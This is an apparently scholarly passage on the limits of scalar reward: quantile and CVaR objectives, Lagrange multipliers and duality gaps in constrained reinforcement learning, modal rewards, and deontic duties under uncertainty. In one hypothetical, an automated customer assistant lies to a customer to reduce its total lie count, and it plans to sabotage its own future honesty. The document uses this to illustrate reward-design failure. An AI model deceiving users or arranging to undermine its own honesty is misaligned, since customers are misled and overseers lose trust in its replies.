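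Quantiles ignore how bad the bad outcomes are. If the gamble paid −1,000 instead of 0, its quantile at level 0.6 would still be 11, but its CVaR at that level would fall from about 1.8 to about −832. A quantile is therefore a poor safeguard against rare disasters. It is better suited to tasks where only reaching a target matters, such as having enough charge to get home.

Marthe and colleagues observe that quantiles violate independence, and the coin that offers 20 is an example. After the toss, the 0.4-quantile is 5 for the certain 5 and 0 for the gamble, so the agent prefers the certain 5. Before the toss, the 0.4-quantile is 5 for the plan to take the 5 and 11 for the plan to gamble, because only a quarter of the gambling plan's outcomes are below 11. The agent therefore prefers the plan to gamble, so the choice that a quantile goal favours can also change over time.

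To optimise a quantile, the designer can again fix a threshold, record the total and search over thresholds. The agent receives 1 at the end if its total reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is the probability of reaching the threshold. The best quantile at level α is the highest threshold that some policy reaches with probability at least 1 − α. In the opening example, the best quantile at level 0.4 is 5, because the agent can reach 5 for certain but 6 only half the time.

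This sudden jump from 0 to 1 causes problems in tasks without a time limit. Ávila Pires and colleagues construct an example in which an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, and the goal is to maximise the probability of a return above 0. Waiting one more step doesn't lower that probability, because a discounted reward is still above 0. A method that compares one step at a time may therefore settle on waiting at every step and never collect the reward. Their guarantees for this kind of goal cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. Their guarantees for CVaR also cover endless discounted tasks, because a shortfall changes gradually.

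The shortcut that fails for CVaR works for quantiles. Hau and colleagues treat α as an allowance for falling short, which the agent can divide among the situations it might face. In the coin example, an agent with an allowance of 0.4 needs none of it if it receives 20, so it can use the whole allowance in the other half of cases, where it becomes 0.8. The gamble's 0.8-quantile is 11 and the certain amount's is 5, so the agent gambles, as it planned before the toss. The order of the choices doesn't matter because there is no opponent, and the agent chooses both the division of the allowance and the policy to raise the quantile. The agent has to remember only its allowance, which always lies between 0 and 1, and not its total, which could grow without limit.

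## Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Many requirements on an agent are limits. The owner of a running robot may want it to go as fast as possible without putting enough torque on its joints to break them. Researchers model such a task as a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises the expected return on one reward while keeping the expected total of a cost within a budget. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

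Like the parent's satisfy-then-maximise rule, these goals violate independence and continuity, so no single reward ranks all policies the way they do. But engineers often need only a good policy, not a full ranking, and many look for one by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward.

### Replacing the budget with a price

At each step the agent receives the original reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The result is again a scalar reward, so any ordinary learning method applies.

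Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. If the agent plays A with probability x, its average reward and average cost are both x. The best policy within the limit therefore plays each action half the time, for an average reward of 0.5.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the agent instead maximises x − λ(x − 0.5). The second term lowers the objective when x is over the budget of 0.5 and raises it when x is under. The table shows what happens at different values of λ.

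| Price λ | Best policy at this price | Its score, x − λ(x − 0.5) | Its average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always A | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Always A | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1 | Every policy | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | Always B | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Always B | 0.75 | 0 |

The second term is never negative for a policy that stays within the budget, so the best score at any nonnegative multiplier is an upper limit on the reward achievable within the budget. The lowest of these limits is 0.5, at a multiplier of 1, and the best policy within the budget also gets a reward of 0.5. This equality is called strong duality, and any difference between the two values is called the duality gap.

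The agreement holds because average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. If we plot each policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the points therefore form a convex shape, as they do for averages over several objectives. The best permitted policy is the highest point at or to the left of the budget. Because the shape is convex, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole shape on or below the line, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier.

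*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for bounded rewards, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack, as always playing B does in the example. It also proves that the duality gap stays small if a sufficiently flexible neural network represents the policy. It concludes that the constrained problem is equivalent to the one with Lagrange multipliers, and that varying the multipliers gives the same trade-offs as varying the constraint limits.

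### The right price without the right policy

In the example, a multiplier of 1 gives the right value but does not identify the right policy. Every policy then scores 0.5, including always playing A, which uses twice the budget. The agent always plays A at any multiplier below 1 and always plays B at any multiplier above 1, so no multiplier makes the equal mix the only best policy.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls it "the scalarization fallacy" to believe that maximising a single reward, with the constraint weighted by the right Lagrange multiplier, solves a constrained task. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's task, always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state, but a constrained MDP may require the agent to choose actions at random. When it does, some fixed-action policy also maximises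 the weighted reward but does not solve the constrained task.

He compares this to rock paper scissors. A player has no reason to mix the three throws equally against an opponent who does, but only the equal mix can't be exploited when the opponent can respond. Similarly, the right policy in a constrained task is the one that still works when the Lagrange multiplier can change.

Paternain and his co-authors later qualified their claim of equivalence in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021). They proved that every policy that solves a constrained problem maximises the priced reward, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. If both prices are below 1, the agent spends too little time in at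 least one of the two regions. If either is above 1, it stays in the region with the higher price for ever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same priced reward, so finding the right one is as hard as solving the original problem.

Such ties are common. When a task has finitely many states and actions, the shape in the plot has straight edges, with a deterministic policy at each corner. A budget that limits the agent almost always falls between two corners. The line that touches the best point then runs along the whole edge, so all the policies on that edge tie, including some under the budget and some over it.

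A fixed Lagrange multiplier is enough to turn a constraint into part of a scalar reward if the trade-off between reward and the constrained quantity is strictly concave. Suppose an agent chooses a level of effort a between 0 and 1, earns a reward of √a, and must keep a at or below 0.25. With a multiplier of 1, the penalised reward √a − a has its only maximum at a = 0.25, which is also the best choice under the constraint. Engineers who control a continuous quantity with diminishing returns may therefore find that a fixed penalty works well.

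### Limits on averages and limits on every run

The counterexample also depends on whether the agent chooses once or many times. If it chooses many times, it can alternate between A and B and meet the budget in every run, and a reward that depends on the history can make alternating better than not alternating. If it chooses only once, the equal mix respects the budget only on average over many runs, and, as with the mining company's coin toss, no reward for a single run can make the mix the only best choice.

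Scalar reward is better suited to a limit that the owner wants to hold in every run. The designer can add the cost so far to the state and give a reward of minus infinity as soon as that cost exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this method to a 2022 proposal by Sootla and colleagues. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the limit, however small, they all score minus infinity and the reward can't be used to rank them. A large finite penalty avoids this, but it allows the agent to accept a small risk of exceeding the limit for a large enough gain.

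Limits on averages are also weaker protection than they may appear, because good luck in some runs can offset violations in others. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on both, or cross to the right, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must not be negative. The agent may cross every time if half the runs start on the left, a third of the time if three quarters do, and never if all of them do. Crossing is equally unsafe in each case, but how often the constraint allows it depends on how many other runs start on the right.

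Szepesvári observes that randomness is hard to defend in products such as autonomous cars, because it raises questions of accountability and makes decisions difficult to explain. He reports a result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book that a task with n constraints needs randomness in at most n states, so a task with a single budget needs it in at most one. When random policies are allowed, computers can find the best one efficiently by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. But deciding whether any policy with fixed actions meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for large cases.

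The proof uses a map of towns connected by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. With three towns, a tour that visits each once and returns home earns 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …, which is 8/7. A shorter loop earns more, and never returning earns only 1. Two constraints, one requiring at least 8/7 and the other at most 8/7, therefore leave only full tours. Finding such a tour on a large map is known to be hard.

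### Letting the price move

Most algorithms for constrained problems adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the agent's cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is under budget. Suppose the multiplier in the two-action example starts at 0.95 and changes by 0.2 times the difference between the cost and the budget. The agent plays A and exceeds the budget by 0.5, so the multiplier rises to 1.05. It then plays B, and the multiplier falls back to 0.95. The agent alternates indefinitely, and its average cost equals the budget, but it never settles on a policy that meets the budget. When training stops, the agent is left with whichever policy it had last.

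In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. With the usual method, the robot swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the floor. A graph that averaged several training runs hid these swings and made learning look stable. The researchers also found that a widely used set of test tasks had limits so extreme that the swings did not occur, so good results on those tasks are weak evidence that the usual method works for moderate limits.

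Szepesvári proposes letting the price change faster than the policy. In his simulation of a two-action problem like the one above, the policy then converged to the equal mix, though slowly and with some oscillation. When the price changed more slowly than the policy, as he says it does in almost all papers on learning with constraints, the policy kept oscillating. He had not seen a complete proof that the faster price works in general.

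ReLOAD keeps the speeds similar but changes the updates. Suppose the price was 0.8 at the last update and is now 0.9, so that A's advantage over B, after its cost is deducted, has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. An ordinary update moves the policy further towards A in proportion to 0.1. ReLOAD doubles the current advantage and subtracts the previous one, which gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the policy stops moving towards A before the price reaches 1. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that the final policy and price converge if both are updated this way, and that changing only one is not enough in general. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in their experiments with them the swings became much smaller, and the robot with the height limit learned to walk on its knees.

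### Making the price part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy may never settle. They add the Lagrange multiplier to the state and train the agent on many values of it, so that it learns the best policy for each. After training, the agent keeps adjusting the multiplier as it acts and switches policies accordingly.

The multiplier then works as a memory of past shortfalls. In the monitoring task, a region's multiplier is proportional to how far the agent's time there has fallen short of the requirement, provided that the multiplier starts at zero and never has to be stopped from going negative. A large shortfall raises the multiplier until the agent goes back to the region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the agent's long-run averages meet the constraints. They also proved that its reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where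 η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the budget. This bound is 0.025 in the two-action example, where η = 0.2 and B = 0.5.

In one test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The usual method keeps adjusting one policy as the multiplier changes. When it was tried on the simpler monitoring task, the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime. An agent that already knows the best policy for each value of the multiplier can switch at once.

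Both methods guarantee only long-run averages, so the agent may violate a limit for a while and make up for it later. This is acceptable for monitoring regions or saving energy, but not for a robot whose joints break the first time it exceeds the limit.

### Whether a moving reward is still a scalar reward

Rewards that change during learning can solve a wider class of problems than budgets. In a convex decision process, the agent minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of how often it takes each action in each state. This class includes matching how often an expert visits each state, exploring all states evenly, and meeting constraints. For example, suppose a robot should divide its time equally between two rooms. If each room has a fixed reward, the robot stays in the room with the higher reward, or has no preference if the rewards are equal. Suppose instead that the reward for each room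 is 0.5 minus the share of time the robot has spent there so far. A robot that has spent 60 per cent of its time in the first room gets −0.1 for staying and 0.1 for moving, so it moves. Like the Lagrange multiplier, the reward has to keep changing. At an equal split both rooms give a reward of 0, so if the rewards were fixed at that point, the robot would have no reason to keep the balance.

In all these methods the agent receives one number at a time, so a defender of scalar reward could claim them as successes. Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history, which would allow a multiplier that responds to past costs. Szepesvári also sees a practical advantage in studying single rewards, because an algorithm designed for one can handle most of a constrained problem while another process adjusts the multiplier. He concludes that researchers should give priority to understanding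 the simpler, single-reward problem thoroughly.

But the reward hypothesis is the stronger claim that pursuing a goal is the same as maximising the expected total of a reward. In the two-action example, the total does not distinguish the right policy from the wrong ones, because once the multiplier has settled at 1, always playing A gets the same total as the equal mix. Moskovitz and colleagues give the same explanation for why ReLOAD does not refute Szepesvári's argument. Their agent reaches the right policy because the policy and the multiplier converge together, whereas an agent trained only on the final reward may end up with a different policy.

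Their experiments are consistent with this. On five simulated movement tasks, agents trained with a fixed multiplier scored lower than those trained with ReLOAD. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers estimated the fixed multiplier by averaging the final multipliers from the agents that oscillated, so it may have been slightly wrong. The changing reward works only because a process outside it tracks the constrained quantity separately and uses the limit to adjust the multiplier. The designer has still specified two quantities and a limit. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints, and this seems right if the hypothesis is about what a reward can express. The limitation matters much less for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only some suitable goal.

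The strongest reply in defence of scalar reward is to make the changing part of the reward a fixed function of a larger state. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, the agent learns the best policy for each multiplier as if it were fixed, so changes to the multiplier remain outside the agent's objective. The 2026 method instead tracks the accumulated cost in the state and adds a reward penalty that depends on how each action changes that cost.

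For example, let the debt be the total cost so far minus 0.5 for each step, and let the charge for a step be the increase in the squared debt. In the two-action problem, playing A with no debt raises the debt to 0.5, for a charge of 0.25 and a net reward of 0.75. Playing A with a debt of 1 raises it to 1.5, for a charge of 1.25 and a net reward of −0.25, while playing B lowers the debt to 0.5 and earns 0.75. The charges over a run add up to the square of the final debt, so an agent that lets its debt grow indefinitely eventually loses more than it earned. The actual method replaces the square with a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, so the charge for a single step stays bounded.

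This reward never changes, and it leads the agent to alternate between A and B in the long run. This result supports the claim that a scalar reward with a memory can handle a budget on a long-run average. The reward does not help the owner whose agent chooses only once.

### When the environment changes

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the right multiplier depends on the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, which the designer usually doesn't know. It also depends on the costs, which can change. Suppose the designer of the two-action agent has fixed the multiplier at 1, and the cost of A then changes, perhaps because A is a robot's fast gait and wears its joints differently on new ground.

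| Cost of A | Price at which A and B tie | Policy at a price of 1 | Its average cost | Best share of A within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | Always A | 0.8 | 62.5 per cent |
| 1 | 1 | Every policy ties | Anything from 0 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 0.5 | Always B | 0 | 25 per cent |

If A's cost falls, the agent exceeds the budget. If it rises, the agent gives up reward it could have earned within the budget. An instruction to keep the average cost below 0.5 remains correct in all three cases, although the agent still must work out how to follow it. This is a good reason to give an agent the budget itself if nobody knows where the agent will operate.

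The table can also support the opposite conclusion. An owner who insists on the budget gives up 1.25 units of reward to avoid a unit of cost in the first environment, but only 0.5 in the third. If the cost is a harm that matters equally wherever it occurs, such as a tonne of pollution, this is inconsistent, and a fixed price better describes what the owner wants. A budget is better when the limit is real, for example because a joint breaks or a law is broken beyond it. The choice therefore depends on the kind of harm, and someone has to make it before the problem can be solved mathematically.

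*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that strong duality can fail when the agent must meet its constraint in the worst of several possible environments. The worst environment depends on the policy, so worst-case reward and cost are no longer weighted sums of a single set of state-action frequencies, and the usual proof of strong duality does not apply. In the paper's counterexample, an agent in one state can stay or take an action that may move it to another state, with a probability that the designer knows only to lie within a certain range. Even the best multiplier then overestimates the reward the agent can earn while meeting the constraint, whereas in the two-action example the best multiplier gave the correct value.

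Ma and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that improves the policy directly, without Lagrange multipliers. In a grid world and a task in which a car must climb a hill, it did better than an earlier method that ignored the uncertainty and could break the worst-case limit. They add that algorithms that use multipliers may still succeed despite a duality gap. They also cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong duality holds for a different class of policies.

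## Duties and goals about what remains possible

A budget limits how much of something an agent does. Other instructions concern what the agent could still do, or forbid certain acts whatever the results. For example, an agent can obey the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" without ever going back, and it can break the instruction by entering a state from which it couldn't return, even if nothing goes wrong on that run.

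### A door that may lock

Philosophers distinguish categorical facts, about what is the case, from modal facts, about what could or must be the case. For example, "nothing travels faster than light" is a categorical claim, while "nothing can travel faster than light" is a modal one. An ordinary reward depends only on the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward, which also depends on the transition function, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. In one of their examples, the agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start.

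Their third theorem states that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on the transition function never affects the ranking.

Suppose two buildings each have a hall, where a robot starts, and a storeroom behind a door. At each step the robot can wait or go through the door. The only difference is that the second building's door locks behind the robot. The modal reward is 1 for going into the storeroom, minus 2 if the robot cannot get back to the hall from there.

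The modal reward for going in and staying is 1 in the first building and −1 in the second, and waiting in the hall earns 0. A designer who knows which building the robot is in can write an ordinary reward of 1 or −1 for going in. But a robot that goes in and stays never tries the door again, so it passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings. Any single ordinary reward therefore gives it the same return in both, and the same is true of a robot that waits in the hall. This means an ordinary reward ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings, while the modal reward reverses their order. Adding memory does not help, because the histories are also identical.

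The size of the loss depends on whether the designer and the robot know which doors lock. Suppose three buildings in ten have a locking door and the designer must choose one reward for all of them. Going in is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average, so the best single reward sends the robot into every storeroom and traps it in three buildings out of ten. A robot that could tell which doors lock would stay out of those storerooms and average 0.7. If it can't tell before going in, it can't do better than 0.4, and the modal reward gains nothing. So there is a loss when the designer doesn't know the environment but the agent can learn about it in time.

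If locking doors had a visible latch, the designer could add the latch to the state and penalise the robot for going through latched doors, but that reward would not cover a door that jams or a ramp too steep to climb back up. Skalse and Abate similarly argue that the designer would have to list every state from which the start is reachable to write the ordinary reward, although much of the purpose of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. They also expect modal instructions to transfer better from a simulator to the real world. If the simulator understates a danger, an agent that avoids only unsafe states may go too close to them, while one that avoids risky states keeps a margin.

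A defender of scalar reward can reply that the reward comes from the environment, so it may differ between buildings. A caretaker who knows the doors could give the robot 1 in one building and −1 in the other. This is a fair reply, but the caretaker still has to work out what the robot could have done, instead of the designer.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way for the agent to do this work itself. Alongside its main task, the agent learns the highest value it could achieve on a second task, returning to the start, which gives a reward of 1 each time it enters the start state and has a discount factor close to 1. It multiplies its main reward by a function of this value that is 0 if return is impossible and approaches 1 as the value grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is at least 50 behind the door that opens and 0 behind the one that locks, so the agent keeps nearly all of its main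 reward in the first storeroom and none in the second.

They did not implement the method, and its formula can give the robot a reason to trap itself. If the main task penalizes the robot by 1 for every step of delay, multiplying by 0 removes that penalty in a locked room. Subtracting a penalty instead avoids this. To keep an agent out of states only a few steps from an unsafe one, they subtract the value of a second task that rewards reaching an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. In the corridor, the penalty would be 1 for moving onto the square beside the stairwell and 0.7 for the middle square. Learning these values is also a problem, because the method assumes that the agent keeps exploring everything. An agent that has to find out by trial which doors lock will get locked in, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a real building.

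### Rewriting duties as consequences

A duty such as "do not lie" tells an agent how to act, not which outcome to bring about. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available, which is much closer to maximising a reward. Philosophers call rewriting a duty in consequentialist form "consequentialising". *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a recipe that James Dreier published in 1993, which counts whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, Dreier gives avoiding broken promises priority over everything else, as a lexicographic reward would.

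The rewritten theory must count the same acts as right as the original does, but it may explain their rightness differently. Brown compares this idea to Douglas Portmore's "Deontic Equivalence Thesis", and he counts Dreier and Portmore among the philosophers who think that every or nearly every moral theory has such a counterpart. If they were right, he argues, consequentialism would be empty, since no moral view could conflict with it.

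To show that some can, Brown defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every situation, the right acts are those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality means that the right choice from a given set of worlds doesn't depend on who is choosing. Suppose that Anna lies in one world and Ben lies in another. A duty not to lie tells Anna to choose the world where Ben lies, and tells Ben to choose the other, so no single ranking fits both.
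- The absence of moral dilemmas means that every situation contains at least one right option. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails if its list of rights is so long that an agent sometimes cannot avoid violating one.
- Dominance means that if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation that includes x. Brown's example of a theory that fails is a tolerant utilitarianism, which permits any act that produces at least 80 per cent of the greatest available well-being.

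The first condition is less of an obstacle for rewards than for consequentialism. Brown considers letting the ranking depend on who is acting, so that each person ranks worlds by their own violations. He objects that if one such ranking fits a theory, many others do too, because nobody's choices depend on how one person's worlds compare with another's, and so there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. But a designer needs only a reward that works, not a unique ranking, and in reinforcement learning each agent can have its own reward.

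Other philosophers dispute that duties conflict with neutral value. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of duty-based ethics do not depend on who is acting. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and Portmore that a consequentialist theory can combine neutral value with constraints on each agent's own acts.

Rewards cannot express dilemmas either, because among finitely many policies at least one always has the highest return, even if the designer regards them all as wrong. This matters little if the agent has to act anyway, but a designer may want the agent to stop and ask when every option is wrong.

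Dominance is a greater difficulty. Under the tolerant theory, if the available outcomes have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the agent must reach at least 96, so 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the agent needs to reach only 80, so 80 is right. The reward for choosing 80 therefore has to depend on what else was available, which makes it a modal reward. An ordinary reward can express the rule only if the state already lists the options and their results.

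### A lie that prevents two lies

Suppose a designer follows Dreier's recipe and charges an agent 1 for every lie, with a discount factor of 0.9. A customer asks an automated assistant today whether an order has shipped. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer will write again on each of the next two days, when the company's script leaves only false replies. A lie today ends the correspondence. The lie costs 1, while the truth costs 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the assistant lies. The duty forbids this, because a true reply is available today. The recipe has replaced the duty not to lie with the aim of reducing the number of lies. (The example needs the later lies to be unavoidable, since otherwise the assistant would tell the truth three times at no cost.)

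If a colleague were going to tell the two later lies, an agent-relative reward would be enough. It penalises the assistant only for its own lies, so telling the truth carries a penalty of 0 and lying a penalty of 1. As a side effect, each assistant in a company would let another lie twice to avoid lying once itself.

When the assistant itself tells all three lies, the reward also has to distinguish the present from the future. The table compares the original reward with some possible repairs.

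| Charge | Cost of the truth today | Cost of a lie today | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every lie | 1.71 | 1 | Lies today to prevent later lies |
| 1 for a lie today and 0 for later lies, with "today" moving forward each day | 0 | 1 | Plans change overnight |
| 1 for a lie only if a true reply was available | 0 | 1 | Accepts situations that force it to lie |
| 1 for a lie today, and half as much with each day that passes | 0.65 | 1 | After ten days, a lie costs about 0.001 |

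The second reward, which is relative to time, follows the duty most closely but disrupts planning. Suppose that a lie tomorrow would earn a sale worth 0.5. Today the assistant values the sale at 0.45 and ignores the lie, so it plans to lie. Tomorrow the lie carries a penalty of 1, so it tells the truth. The assistant therefore has a reason today to sabotage its own honesty tomorrow, even though it is honest every day. It would give up as much as 0.45 in reward to have the script leave no true reply tomorrow.

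This happens because the assistant in effect has a discount factor of 0 for lies and 0.9 for everything else. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 paper by Silviu Pitis and colleagues, which showed that an agent's best policy may change over time when it adds up rewards with different discount factors. Methods that work backwards from the last step rely on the agent later doing what looks best now, and this assistant does not.

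The third reward avoids the problem. It is a fixed function of the state, as long as the state shows which replies are available, so ordinary planning works. But for a trivial bonus, the assistant would accept a job that forced it to lie every day. The designer could add a penalty for entering such situations, but telling the truth today also leads to one, so too large a penalty would make the assistant lie again.

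A lower discount factor would also have stopped the lie. At 0.5, the discounted penalties for even an endless series of later lies total at most 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so preventing them never justifies a lie today. But an agent with that discount factor gives almost no weight to anything more than a few steps away.

### How likely must a breach be?

The assistant knows when it is lying, but an agent is often unsure whether an act would break a rule. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this as an objection to absolute prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian. The drive would be wrong if the prohibition on killing required certainty that nobody would die.

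A natural rule is to permit an act if the probability of a breach is below some threshold, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Smith and Jackson use a case about two skiers to show a deeper problem. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory tells you to shoot deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids shooting people who are a danger by accident, and you don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

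Suppose the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and each of the two skiers has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve this, because one bullet might kill both skiers. Killing them would then be permissible with two bullets but not with one, which seems absurd.

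Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to the risk to each person, not to the total risk. The risk to each skier is then 6 per cent, however many bullets you use. Michael Huemer objected that this rule favours spreading risks over many people. Under a 10 per cent threshold, it permits exposing ten people to an independent risk of 9 per cent each, which gives a 61 per cent chance of harming at least one, but forbids exposing one person to a risk of 11 per cent. The original problem also returns when several acts endanger the same person.

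An infinite penalty fails in the same way as cost limits. Every act that carries some risk scores minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer a careful drive to a drunken one. A lexicographic reward does prefer the careful drive, but it makes the agent reduce the probability of a breach whatever else it must give up, as with the taxi that stays in its garage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach implausibly fanatical.

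Finite penalties work better than infinite ones. Suppose killing an innocent person scores −1,000, saving a life scores 1, and killing an attacker scores 0. You should then shoot a skier who threatens ten people if the chance that he is innocent is below 1 per cent, and the answer is the same whether two such skiers would be killed by one bullet or two. This prohibition is not absolute, because saving more than 1,000 people would outweigh it. Some philosophers keep it absolute by capping the total value of the lives saved. If the cap is 100, no number of lives justifies killing someone who is certainly innocent, but a large enough number justifies a risk of just under 10 per cent.

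That limit also makes an agent extremely cautious as it gets close. An agent whose past rescues are already worth 99 can gain less than 1 from any further rescue, so it would not accept even a 0.1 per cent risk of killing someone to save a million people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this caution among the known drawbacks of the approach.

These proposals all score an act by what it might lead to, but some duties are hard to score that way. If someone recklessly endangers you and you escape harm by luck, you may still have a complaint, because they risked your life. A reward that depends only on the outcome treats this act like a safe one. To penalise recklessness, the reward has to depend on what could have happened, as a modal reward does.

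### "Never X" and "eventually Y"

Computer scientists often write prohibitions and targets as sentences in linear temporal logic (LTL), using operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", and rank policies by their probability of satisfying the sentence. These sentences describe only what happens, so LTL can express "eventually return to the start" but not "always be able to return", which is about what could happen.

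Some LTL goals require memory, which a reward machine can provide. Suppose a robot must fetch a parcel and then reach its dock. The machine starts in a state where docking earns nothing, and switches to a state where docking earns 1 when the robot picks up the parcel. Adding the machine's state to the robot's own state makes the reward Markovian, and doing so doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities.

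Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities can't always turn an LTL goal into a discounted reward whose best policies are also best for the goal. This is impossible even for "eventually Y".

Suppose an agent can take a fast route, where it reaches Y on the first step with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks down permanently, or a slow route, where it has a small chance of reaching Y at each step. The slow route eventually reaches Y with probability 1, so it is better for the goal. If the reward is 1 on reaching Y, the fast route is worth 0.8 at any discount factor. The table shows what the slow route is worth.

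| Slow route's chance of reaching Y per step | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1 per cent | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

For any given slow route, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the agent choose correctly, but with that same discount factor, some slower route will make it choose wrongly. A designer who doesn't know the route therefore can't tell how close to 1 the discount factor must be.

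The proof extends this to every bounded discounted reward. Discounting makes the rewards beyond some step too small to matter, so a route that probably arrives after that step earns nearly the same as one that never arrives. A fast route with a high enough chance of success must then earn more than the slow route, even though it sometimes fails. Alur and colleagues point out that this holds even if the reward depends on the entire history, so adding memory does not solve the problem.

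The same result holds for "never X". Suppose X is a disaster, the agent receives a reward of −1 when it happens, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent will then choose a certain disaster after 50 steps, which lowers its expected return by about 0.005, over a 1 per cent chance of disaster now, which lowers it by 0.01.

The problem comes from discounting, not from using a single number. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on first reaching Y, the expected undiscounted total equals the probability of ever reaching Y. Alur and colleagues obtain the same result with a long-run average. A reward machine gives 1 at every step after the agent reaches Y or, for "never X", at every step until X happens. The average over an endless run is then 1 for success and 0 for failure, so these two goals do not count against Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns an expected total.

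Long-run average reward fails for a goal such as "visit the charger infinitely often". Suppose an agent on one route has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down and otherwise visits the charger at every step for ever, while an agent on another route is certain to visit it once every 10,000 steps. The second route is better because it is certain to achieve the goal. But a machine that gives a reward of 1 for each visit scores the first route 0.9 and the second 0.0001. A machine that gives 1 whenever the last visit was fewer than 1,000 steps ago still scores the second route only 0.1. Alur and colleagues proved that every such machine fails in some environment, because its memory is finite and the gaps between visits can always be too long for it. They left open whether a designer who knows the states and actions, but not the probabilities, could build a suitable machine for each case.

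Earlier attempts to translate LTL into rewards had similar problems. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first translation in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it in 2019. The later translations have adjustable settings and are correct only in a limit that the settings never reach, much as the discount factors in the table are safe for every route only in the limit of 1.

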